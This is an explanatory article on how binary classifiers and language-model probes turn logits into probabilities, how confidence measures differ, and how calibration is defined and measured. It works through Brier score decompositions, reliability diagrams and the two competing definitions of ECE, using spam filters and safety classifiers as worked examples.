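# Classifier output probabilities as confidence scores, and their calibration

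## Scores, probabilities and confidence in binary classifiers and probes

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and not spam, harmful and harmless requests, or true and false statements. Most classifiers output a number between 0 and 1 before they output a label, and people usually read that number as a probability, taking 0.8 from a spam filter to mean an 80% chance of spam. Companies and researchers block requests with high scores, send those with scores near the middle to a human, or average the scores over a day's traffic to estimate how well the system is working. Whether the scores are reliable enough for these uses depends partly on how the classifier computes them, and for a simple classifier the arithmetic can be done by hand.

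### One case, from features to label

Suppose a spam filter uses two features: how many links a message contains, and whether the sender is in the address book (1 for yes, 0 for no). A message with three links from a stranger gives the list x = (3, 0). The filter has a weight for each feature, w = (0.9, −2.0), and a constant, the bias, b = −1.3. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds everything up:

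z = w·x + b = 0.9 × 3 − 2.0 × 0 − 1.3 = 1.4

This raw score z is the logit. It can take any value, positive or negative. The sigmoid function σ then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)) ≈ 0.80

The result, p, is the predicted probability of the positive class, here spam. The filter labels a message spam when p exceeds the usual cutoff of 0.5, so this one goes to the junk folder. If the sender had been in the address book, z would have been −0.6 and p about 0.35, and the filter would have labeled the message "not spam".

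Inverting the sigmoid gives z = ln(p/(1−p)), so the logit z is the natural logarithm of the odds. One more link adds 0.9 to z, which multiplies the odds of spam by e^0.9, about 2.5, whatever the other features are. Because the sigmoid always rises, a cutoff on p is also a cutoff on z. Cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.9 on p correspond to cutoffs of 0 and about 2.2 on z.

The weights come from training on cases with known labels. For each case, the training program computes a loss, which is −log p if the true label is positive and −log(1−p) if it is negative. An output of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the message is spam and 1.61 if it isn't, while an output of 0.99 on an innocent message gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss. Statisticians call this method logistic regression.

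### Layers, hidden states and probes

A person picked the features in the spam filter. A probe takes its features from inside a neural network instead.

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists. The lists that pass between layers are called hidden states. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines the remaining steps. Each layer adds to every token's list a weighted mix of the lists at other positions, then adds the output of a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output step turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour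 Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 hidden states after its layers, and any of them can serve as x.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for networks that recognise images. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer without changing the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same body.

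Probes of language models use the same method. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), for instance, takes prompts that contain two numerals and records the hidden state h at the last token, the only position with access to the whole prompt. It then fits σ(w·h + b) to predict whether the first numeral is larger, using the same loss as the spam filter plus a penalty on large weights. The probe's label is "first is larger" exactly when the logit is above zero.

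Probes need little extra computation because the network computes its hidden states anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model check each request. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, its language model. The researchers chose the cutoff on labelled data, rather than simply using 0.5, by weighing missed attacks against false alarms and giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

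### "Yes" and "No" as a classifier

A language model can also serve as a binary classifier with no probe at all. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model generate an answer to a question, put that answer into a new prompt, and offered two options: (A) True, (B) False. The probability on the "True" option is P(True). Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used a version with "Yes" and "No" to check answers to medical exam questions. If q(Yes) and q(No) are the model's probabilities for those two next tokens, then

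P(True) = q(Yes) / (q(Yes) + q(No))

With q(Yes) = 0.24 and q(No) = 0.06, P(True) is 0.8.

P(True) has the same form as a probe. A model's next-token probabilities are proportional to e raised to each token's logit, so the formula reduces to σ(z(Yes) − z(No)). Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) write out this reduction in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. In the transformer as Yang and colleagues define it, each token's logit is a weighted sum of the entries in the last hidden state. P(True) is therefore a linear classifier on that hidden state, and its weights are the "Yes" weights minus the "No" weights. These weights come from training the language model, whereas a probe's weights come from labelled examples of the task.

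Plaud and colleagues use the match between cutoffs on p and cutoffs on z to set a probability cutoff for commercial models that do not return probabilities but let users add a constant to a token's logit. If a user subtracts 2.2 from the logit of "Yes", restricts the model to the two words and has it output the more probable one, it outputs "Yes" exactly when P(True) is at least 0.9.

The formula discards the probability on tokens other than "Yes" and "No", which was 70% in the example. *Granite Guardian* (2024), a safety classifier built on a language model, recovers a little of it by adding up spelling variants of each word before dividing. Other safety classifiers use pairs such as "safe" and "unsafe", as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The choice of words can change the probabilities. In *Coherence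 Under Commitment* (2026), swapping YES/NO for True/False moved them by about 0.1, although the ranking of the cases stayed stable. The facts hadn't changed, so at least one of the two sets of probabilities was inaccurate.

### Confidence

The probability p concerns the positive class. Often people want to know something else, namely how far to trust the label that the classifier gave. The standard measure is the confidence, the probability of whichever class won:

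c = max(p, 1−p)

At p = 0.03 the label is negative and the confidence c is 0.97. Sorting cases by p therefore gives a different order from sorting them by c, since a very low p means a high c. *Estimating Multi-label Accuracy using Labelset Distributions* (2022) defines the confidence of a binary classifier as the expected accuracy of its prediction, so a probability of 0.6 for the predicted class means an expected accuracy of 0.6.

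Other measures of confidence include the distance of p from 0.5, |p − 0.5|, often doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1; the size of the logit, |z|; and one minus the entropy, 1 − H. The entropy H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) measures uncertainty in bits and peaks at 1 when p = 0.5.

| p | Label | max(p, 1−p) | \|p − 0.5\| | 2\|p − 0.5\| | \|z\| | 1 − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | negative | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 3.48 | 0.81 |
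| 0.4 | negative | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | negative (tie) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | positive | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | positive | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 4.60 | 0.92 |

Every measure in the table puts the five cases in the same order, with 0.5 the least certain, then 0.4, 0.8, 0.03 and 0.99. That holds for any set of cases, because each measure is a function of c alone:

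- |p − 0.5| = c − 0.5
- 2|p − 0.5| = 2c − 1
- |z| = log(c/(1−c))
- 1 − H = 1 + c log₂ c + (1−c) log₂(1−c)

All four rise steadily as c goes from 0.5 to 1, so the choice of measure makes no difference if the only task is to pick the hundred least certain cases for a human to check. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) used binary classifiers to choose the best algorithm for a given problem and sought labels only for the most uncertain cases. It considered three selection rules, based on the top probability, the gap between the two probabilities and the entropy. All three would have picked the same cases, and it implemented the top-probability rule.

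If 80 of 100 cases with p = 0.8 are positive, the label "positive" is right 80% of the time, and only max(p, 1−p) gives that figure. The 0.60 in the doubled column is the share right minus the share wrong, not a 60% chance of being right. At p = 0.4, the same misreading would give a 20% chance, which is worse than a coin toss.

The size of the logit, |z|, has no upper limit, so people are unlikely to mistake it for a probability. Dividing it by the length of w gives the distance between the case and the boundary where p = 0.5. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) objects to treating this distance as confidence, because a case with large feature values tends to lie far from any boundary, whichever class it belongs to. The same objection applies to max(p, 1−p), because it increases with |z|.

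With three or more classes, the measures can disagree about which prediction is more certain, because the top probability no longer determines the others. *Useful Confidence Measures* (Yona, Feder and Laish, 2022) gives an example with ten classes, in which two cases both assign 0.9 to the first class. One assigns the remaining 0.1 to the second class, and the other spreads it evenly over the other nine. The maximum is 0.9 in both cases. The spread-out case looks more certain by the gap between the top two classes, which is larger (0.89 against 0.80), but less certain by entropy, which is also larger (0.79 bits against 0.47).

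### Where the cases come from, and two ways to score a classifier

Training data are the cases used to set a classifier's weights. A classifier usually does better on them than on new cases, so developers test it on labelled cases kept out of training, called held-out data. Deployment data are the cases the classifier scores in use, generally without labels. Software processes cases in groups called batches. In training, a batch is the set of cases used for one adjustment of the weights. In use, it is any group of cases scored together, such as an hour's requests.

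Keeping the training and test sets separate takes some care. Mishra and colleagues turned each of 500 exam facts into a correct statement and an incorrect one, and kept both on the same side of the split so that the probe was never trained on one and tested on the other. However, they chose the best layer using the held-out statements, which slightly inflates the results. The data in deployment can also differ from both sets. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on very long ones, which real users also send.

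The base rate is the share of cases that are positive, and accuracy is the share of the classifier's labels that are correct. Each is hard to interpret without the other. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) describes a yes/no problem, derived from a thousand-class image task, in which 25 of 25,000 examples are positive. A classifier that always outputs "no" would be 99.9% accurate but miss all 25 positive examples.

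AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't reward that trick. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose that in the table above the cases at 0.99, 0.8 and 0.4 are truly positive and those at 0.5 and 0.03 are negative. The positive case scores higher in five of the six positive–negative pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. At the 0.5 cutoff, four of the five labels are right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every p leaves it unchanged. But no case then exceeds 0.5, so every label becomes "negative" and accuracy falls to 40%.

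### What the sigmoid leaves open

Multiplying the spam filter's weights and bias by ten raises the example message's logit from 1.4 to 14. Every message keeps its label and its rank, so accuracy and AUROC don't change. However, the example message's estimated probability of being spam rises from 0.80 to 0.999999. Both probabilities come from a sigmoid, but at most one can match the share of such messages that are actually spam. Statisticians call this match calibration.

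This happens with real probes. Mishra and colleagues' probes separated correct from incorrect medical statements fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.78 on held-out facts in the style they were trained on, but the researchers warn against reading the raw outputs as probabilities that a statement is correct. *Probability calibration*, in the manual for the software library scikit-learn, says that a predicted probability gives "some kind of confidence". The vague wording is appropriate, because a sigmoid guarantees that the output is between 0 and 1 but not that it matches how often the classifier is right. When a classifier outputs 0.8, is it right about 80% of the time, how could anyone find out, and what can they do if it isn't?

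## What it means for a probability to match observed accuracy

Weather forecasters met this question early, because they announce probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed:

| Forecast probability of rain | Share of cases in which it rained |
|---|---|
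| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

The forecasts were informative, since rain became more common as the forecast probability rose, but most of the probabilities were much too high. When the forecaster was at least 80% sure of rain, it rained half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

In 1982 the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, called a forecaster well calibrated if, over the long run, it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast value. For a binary classifier the same condition reads

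P(Y = 1 | p) = p

Y is the true label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and the vertical bar means "among the cases with this predicted probability". The equation has to hold for every p that the classifier outputs. Plotting the observed share of positives against p gives what Dawid calls the calibration curve, which is the diagonal for a calibrated classifier. Brier's forecaster was below the diagonal from 0.2 upward, but Dawid cites a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler in which experienced weather forecasters were well calibrated on the whole.

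Observed accuracy is measured over some population of cases, such as last month's email or one city's weather. A classifier is therefore calibrated only with respect to a population, and a spam filter that is calibrated on one company's mail may not be calibrated on another's.

### Balance and confidence calibration

People often check only for balance, which is weaker than calibration, and report it as calibration. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, offers a general definition under which predictions are calibrated on a set of cases if the predicted probabilities add up to the number of positives in the set. The equation above applies this test to each set of cases that share a value of p. Balance applies it only to the full set of cases, so it requires only that the average p equal the base rate. Developers can achieve balance on a labelled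 dataset just by changing the classifier's bias b until the two match, but this doesn't make the individual values of p right.

Confidence calibration is a different property from calibration, because it concerns the confidence c = max(p, 1−p) instead of p. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) defines it to mean that, among predictions made with confidence c, a share c are correct.

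Suppose a safety classifier scores 200 requests. It gives p = 0.8 to 100 of them, of which 90 are harmful, and p = 0.2 to the other 100, of which 30 are harmful. Both probabilities are 0.1 too low, but the classifier's confidence still matches its accuracy exactly. Confidence is the probability of the predicted label, which is 0.8 for all 200 requests. The classifier labels the first 100 "harmful" and is right 90 times, and it labels the other 100 "harmless" and is right 70 times, so its accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80%.

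Converting p to the confidence c = max(p, 1−p) hid the error. If p is 0.1 too low, the confidence is 0.1 too low when the predicted label is positive, because c equals p, and 0.1 too high when it is negative, because c equals 1−p. These errors cancel here when cases with the same confidence are grouped together, so expected calibration error, a common summary of miscalibration, would be zero if computed from confidence. A company that relied on it would expect 20 harmful requests among the hundred it let through, but would get 30.

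Balance does detect this error, because the average p is 0.5 while the base rate is 120 out of 200, or 0.6. Checking confidence separately for each label also detects it, because the label and c together determine p.

A classifier can be perfectly balanced and still be overconfident, meaning that its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. Suppose it gives 0.9 to 100 requests, of which 70 are harmful, and 0.1 to another 100, of which 30 are harmful. The predicted probabilities add up to 100, which equals the number of harmful requests, so balance is perfect. But the classifier's confidence in its predicted class is 0.9 for every request, while its accuracy is only 0.7.

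The two examples show that neither balance nor confidence calibration guarantees the other, but calibration guarantees both. If the sums match on every set of cases with equal p, they match on all the cases together, which is balance. Confidence calibration also follows. For example, predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time, because they consist of cases at p = 0.8, where the positive label is right that often, and cases at p = 0.2, where the negative label is right that often.

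### Calibration within subgroups

Errors can also cancel inside a single value of p. Suppose a classifier gives 0.8 to 200 requests, 100 short and 100 long, and that 90 of the short ones and 70 of the long ones are harmful. The overall share is 80%, as it should be. Yet a moderator who can see how long a request is would do better to use 0.9 and 0.7. The stronger demand is that the equation hold within each subgroup as well:

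P(Y = 1 | p, group) = p

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who announces 50% every evening is calibrated overall but misses the pattern, since the forecast is still 50% on the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. Dawid therefore lets the tester check calibration on days chosen using anything the forecaster knew at the time, such as only Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

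Dawid (1982) proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run on any set of days chosen without seeing their outcomes. Miscalibration on even one such set therefore counts against the forecasts. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) point out that without this feedback, a forecaster can expect calibration only under further conditions. Dawid also notes that the forecaster must remain certain of long-run calibration however bad the record so far, so only a comparison with outcomes can show whether the forecasts are calibrated.

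Only a classifier that is never wrong or unsure could be calibrated on every possible subgroup, because a subgroup can be a single case, where the share of positives is either 0 or 1. The usual compromise is to test only subgroups that can be distinguished using the classifier's input. Dawid gives the example of a violence-risk questionnaire that sorts offenders into nine categories. If a forecaster knows only each offender's category, the forecasts pass every such test only if they equal the actual reoffending rate in each category. For classifiers with many features, computer scientists call calibration on a large collection of overlapping subgroups multicalibration.

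Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that a classifier is calibrated if and only if the cases can be grouped so that each case's p is the share of positives in its group. Calibrated classifiers can therefore differ greatly in how specific their probabilities are. The finest possible grouping puts only cases with identical features together, which makes p as specific as those features allow. The coarsest puts all the cases into one group, so every case gets the base rate.

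### Calibration and discrimination

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, use the coarse extreme to build a classifier that is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which cases to check. Their population has two equal-sized groups, one with 90% positive cases and the other with 10%. The classifier gives every case p = 0.5. Half of all cases are positive, so the equation holds exactly at the only value the classifier outputs. Within each group, however, p differs from the actual positive rate by 0.4.

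This classifier lacks discrimination, the ability to separate positives from negatives. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every positive case ties with every negative one and a tie counts as half. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show that forecasts are useful, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, remarks that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if how much information they contain doesn't matter. Confidence calibration has the same weakness. As Martin-Maroto and colleagues observe, a classifier can report its overall accuracy as the confidence of every prediction. It will then be perfectly confidence-calibrated, but its confidence won't help identify which predictions are wrong.

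A classifier can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, it might assign a positive-class probability of 0.51 to every positive case and 0.49 to every negative one. All its labels would be right and its AUROC would be 1, but its confidence in each label would be 0.51 when it should be 1.

AUROC doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If you replace every score p with g(p), where g is strictly increasing, the scores keep their order and the AUROC stays the same. For example, the overconfident classifier with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and true rates of 0.7 and 0.3 has an AUROC of 0.70. Changing the scores to 0.7 and 0.3 makes it perfectly calibrated, and changing them to 0.999 and 0.001 makes it much more overconfident, but the AUROC is still 0.70 in both cases.

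The proof works only if g is *strictly* increasing. If g is flat in places, it can map different scores to the same value, which may change the AUROC.

### The Brier score and its parts

Brier also introduced a score that reflects both calibration and discrimination. In its modern form, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of the positive class and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst score. Brier's original formula also added the squared error of the "no rain" probability, which doubles the score. In the article's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.095 on the modern scale (0.19 on Brier's). Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21 (0.42 on Brier's).

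Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the score into three parts. The derivation needs two quantities besides p:

- r(x) is the share of positives among cases with features x.
- r(p) is the share of positives among cases with predicted probability p. The classifier is calibrated when r(p) = p.

Start with cases that have the same features x. They all get the same p. A share r(x) of them are positive, with squared error (1−p)², and the rest are negative, with squared error p². Their average squared error is

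r(x)(1−p)² + (1−r(x))p² = (p − r(x))² + r(x)(1−r(x))

You can check this by multiplying out both sides. The last term doesn't depend on p, so the average error is lowest when p = r(x). A forecaster who exaggerates can therefore expect a worse score. Brier wanted a score that nobody could improve by stating something other than their real estimate. Statisticians call such scores proper.

Cases with different features may share a value of p, and r(p) is the average of r(x) over all of them. Write the gap p − r(x) as the sum of p − r(p) and r(p) − r(x), and square it. This gives the two squares plus twice their product. Among cases with the same p, the factor p − r(p) is constant and the factor r(p) − r(x) averages to zero, so the product averages to zero too. What remains is

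Brier score = average of (p − r(p))² + average of (r(p) − r(x))² + average of r(x)(1−r(x))

The average of (p − r(p))² measures miscalibration. The average of (r(p) − r(x))² measures the information lost when the classifier compresses its features into one number. It is positive whenever cases with different true rates get the same score. The average of r(x)(1−r(x)) measures the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true rate for every combination of features.

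In the example with the constant score, p and r(p) are both 0.5, so miscalibration is zero. The true rates r(x) are 0.9 and 0.1, each 0.4 away from r(p), so the information lost is 0.4² = 0.16. The remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both groups. The three terms add up to 0.25, which matches the squared error (0.5 − y)² whether y is 0 or 1.

The table also includes the two safety classifiers from earlier, assuming their features distinguish only two kinds of request, one for each score.

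| Scores | True rates | Miscalibration | Information lost | Irreducible | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| always 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The only calibrated classifier in the table has the lowest AUROC and ties for the worst Brier score, 0.25. The overconfident classifier in the middle row has the same Brier score, which it would also have gotten by outputting 0.5 for every request. It separates harmful from harmless requests, but its overconfidence raises its Brier score as much as the separation lowers it. If it had output 0.7 and 0.3 instead, its Brier score would have been 0.21.

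The parts need different remedies. A function that corrects the scores after training can remove miscalibration, but its only input is p, so it can't distinguish inputs that have the same p. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true rates. Correcting the scores brought miscalibration close to zero and left the lost information essentially unchanged, while a model with both available features instead of one lost much less. The "irreducible" part is irreducible only for a given set of features. For a probe, x is the hidden state at one layer, so a probe at another layer has different features and may have a different irreducible part.

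Measuring all three parts is hard outside a simulation. A hidden state can have thousands of entries, and two texts almost never produce the same one, so we can't find r(x) by counting. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful reference model as a stand-in, but the resulting split between lost information and irreducible uncertainty is only as accurate as that model.

An older decomposition avoids r(x) altogether. Höltgen traces the first split of the Brier score, into a calibration part and a sharpness part, to Sanders in 1963. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, then introduced the three-part version that meteorologists still use:

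Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. Resolution is the average of (r(p) − base rate)², so it is high when outcome rates differ widely between scores. Reliability is the miscalibration term again, and despite its name, its best value is zero.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that reliability, resolution and uncertainty can be computed from the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, corrected forecasts that replace each p with r(p), and forecasts that always give the base rate. For the overconfident classifier, these scores are 0.25, 0.21 and 0.25. Reliability is the original score minus the corrected score, 0.04. Resolution is the base-rate score minus the corrected score, also 0.04. Uncertainty is the base-rate score, 0.25. Murphy's decomposition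 needs only forecasts and outcomes, but it can't show whether low resolution comes from a classifier that uses its features poorly or from features that contain little information.

Bröcker proved that Murphy's decomposition exists for every proper score, not only squared error, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado proved the same for theirs. Proper scores include the log loss that developers use to train most classifiers and probes. In the constant-score example, the average log loss is 0.693, of which 0.368 is lost information, 0.325 is irreducible and none is miscalibration. Training on log loss therefore rewards both calibration and discrimination, so a lower loss doesn't by itself show that calibration has improved.

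### Does a calibrated 0.7 describe the case or the group?

If a calibrated classifier gives a request a score of p = 0.7, then by definition 70% of the requests with that score are harmful. It is hard to say what would make it true that this particular request has a 70% chance of being harmful, since it either is harmful or isn't. As *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out, such cases don't repeat, so there is no way to measure an individual probability directly.

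Every case belongs to many groups of similar cases, so a probability estimated from the frequency in a group depends on which group is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of an insurer who asks only for a client's age. The insurer will calculate the client's risk from people born in the same year, but would calculate a different risk if it grouped him with other men instead. In Dawid's example, Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His failure rate in other exams and the failure rate of other students in statistics are both sensible estimates of his risk of failing, and they usually differ.

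Adding more detail doesn't solve the problem. The more characteristics a group has to share with Karl, the fewer people it contains, until only Karl is left. Dawid sees little evidence that the frequency stabilizes as the group shrinks.

Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting from individual forecasts and asking what group frequencies imply about them. If two forecasters use the same information and are calibrated on every subgroup that this information can pick out, their forecasts must converge in the long run. Group frequencies therefore almost determine the individual forecasts. But the result holds only in the limit. Either forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still be calibrated, so the result doesn't fix the value for any single case. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, though forecasts that have passed many calibration tests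 deserve some trust.

Even when a risk score is calibrated within groups, a group's frequency isn't necessarily the right probability for each of its members. Defenders of within-group calibration often argue that it gives a score the same meaning for everyone, regardless of group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that this assumes the chosen groups are the relevant ones.

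Höltgen goes further and argues that all probabilities, even those in a casino, depend on what the predictor chooses to take into account. In the 1960s, for example, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the wheel's seemingly objective odds allow, and used it successfully.

The most defensible reading of a calibrated 0.7 is that it is a frequency among cases with the same score, and a sensible betting probability for someone who knows only that score. Anyone who knows more about the case should use that knowledge, as the moderator does when they can see that a request is long. Two calibrated classifiers can therefore give the same case different scores. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's population, a classifier that ignores the groups gives a certain case 0.5, and one that uses them gives it 0.9. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second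 has a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the first.

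## Measuring the mismatch with a finite sample

A score of 0.7 is calibrated if 70% of the cases that receive it are positive, so checking it takes several cases with that score, but most classifiers rarely give two cases the same score. A probe run on 1,000 texts will usually output about 1,000 different values of p, so the share of positives at nearly every value is either 0 or 1. The standard remedy, which Brier used for rain forecasts in 1950, is to group nearby scores into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of positives.

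### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Suppose people have labelled 100 requests that a safety classifier scored. The table groups them into four bins of equal width. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the requests in a bin have the same p.

| Bin | Requests | p | Expected harmful | Actually harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 40 | 0.10 | 4 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 8 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
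| 0.5–0.75 | 10 | 0.60 | 6 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.75–1 | 30 | 0.90 | 27 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram is a calibration curve drawn from binned scores. It plots the share of positives in each bin against the bin's average p. Here the points are (0.10, 0.15), (0.40, 0.55), (0.60, 0.80) and (0.90, 0.80). A point above the diagonal means that p is too low, and one below it that p is too high. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) has this the wrong way round. This classifier underestimates the risk of most requests and overestimates the risk of the 30 with the highest scores.

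Each bin's point should be plotted at the average score in the bin, not at the bin's midpoint. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) shows why with eight cases in two bins. One of the four cases with a score of 0 is positive, as are three of the four with a score of 1. Both points fall exactly on the diagonal when plotted at the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75, although every score is 0.25 too extreme.

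The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.10

The expected calibration error can also be calculated directly from the counts. The expected and actual numbers of harmful requests in the four bins differ by 2, 3, 2 and 3, which adds up to 10 out of 100 requests, or 0.10. Some studies also report the largest gap in any bin, called the maximum calibration error. Here it is 0.20, from the bin with only ten requests. The largest gap typically comes from a small bin, because small bins produce large gaps by chance.

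### Two numbers called ECE

The calculation above compares p with the share of positives, but many papers instead compare the confidence c with accuracy. On the same 100 requests, this version of ECE is 0.06.

We get it by grouping the requests by confidence. The 30 requests with p = 0.40 or 0.60 all have c = 0.6, so a calibrated classifier would be expected to label 18 of them correctly, and this one gets 17 right (9 harmless and 8 harmful). The 70 with p = 0.10 or 0.90 have c = 0.9, so 63 labels should be right, and 58 are. The differences are 1 and 5, which add up to 6 out of 100. The other four errors cancel out because p is too low at both 0.40 and 0.60, which makes c too high at 0.40 and too low at 0.60, as in the earlier example of confidence calibration.

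If the bins are symmetric around 0.5, this cancellation can only lower the result, so the confidence version never exceeds the positive-rate version. An odd number of bins can be an exception, because the middle bin contains scores on both sides of 0.5. Papers that report the confidence version for a binary classifier therefore usually make it look better calibrated than the positive-rate version would.

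Software packages differ in how they define binary ECE. PyCalib has a version that compares p with the share of positives, and scikit-learn draws its calibration curves the same way. The netcal documentation defines ECE by accuracy and confidence, as does TorchMetrics' *calibration error* page, which calls even the binary metric "Top-label Calibration Error". PyHealth offers both. Documentation and code don't always agree, but running a function on two positive cases with p = 0.23 and p = 0.77 shows which version it computes. The positive-rate version gives 0.50 and the confidence version gives 0.27.

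Papers also differ in which version of ECE they use. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) traces the confidence version to the influential 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues on neural networks with many classes, and notes that work on binary classifiers uses the share of positives. *RCProb* (2026) uses confidence and accuracy with ten bins. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) defines ECE by the probability that a case is positive but estimates it from accuracy and confidence. Anyone who acts on p itself, for example by blocking requests when p is above 0.9, needs the positive-rate version.

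### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Binning can also hide errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 1 holds 100 requests with p = 0.82, of which 92 are harmful, and 100 with p = 0.98, of which 88 are harmful. The average p and the share of harmful requests are both 0.90, so the gap is zero. Yet every score in the bin is off by 0.10, and the requests with the higher score are harmful less often.

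Splitting the bin at 0.9 would reveal both gaps. Splitting bins can raise ECE or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. For one set of 1,065 predictions in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), ECE averaged over groups of cases was 0.133 with five equal-width bins, 0.143 with ten and 0.156 with twenty. The ranking of the original scores and two corrected versions stayed the same under all five binning rules tested, but that isn't guaranteed. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of an image classifier trained on different amounts of data. The trend between ECE and predictive quality with 5 bins was the opposite of the trend with 2,000 bins.

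### How large ECE is by chance

Using more bins allows a finer comparison of confidence with accuracy, but leaves fewer cases in each bin. Ten flips of a fair coin usually don't give exactly five heads, and for the same reason a perfectly calibrated classifier almost never has an ECE of zero. We can work out roughly what its ECE will be.

Take a bin of m cases that all have score p, and suppose that p is exactly right. The observed share of positives then varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/m). The gap is the absolute size of this deviation. If the deviation follows a normal distribution, its average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. So

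average gap ≈ √(2p(1−p) / (πm))

For ten cases at p = 0.5, this is about 0.13. At p = 0.05 it is about 0.05, because there is less room for chance when nearly all the labels are the same. If N cases spread evenly over B bins that cover the whole range from 0 to 1, averaging over the bins gives

ECE from chance alone ≈ 0.31 × √(B/N)

Lu and colleagues give the same dependence on √(B/N). With ten bins, the formula gives:

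| Labelled cases | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

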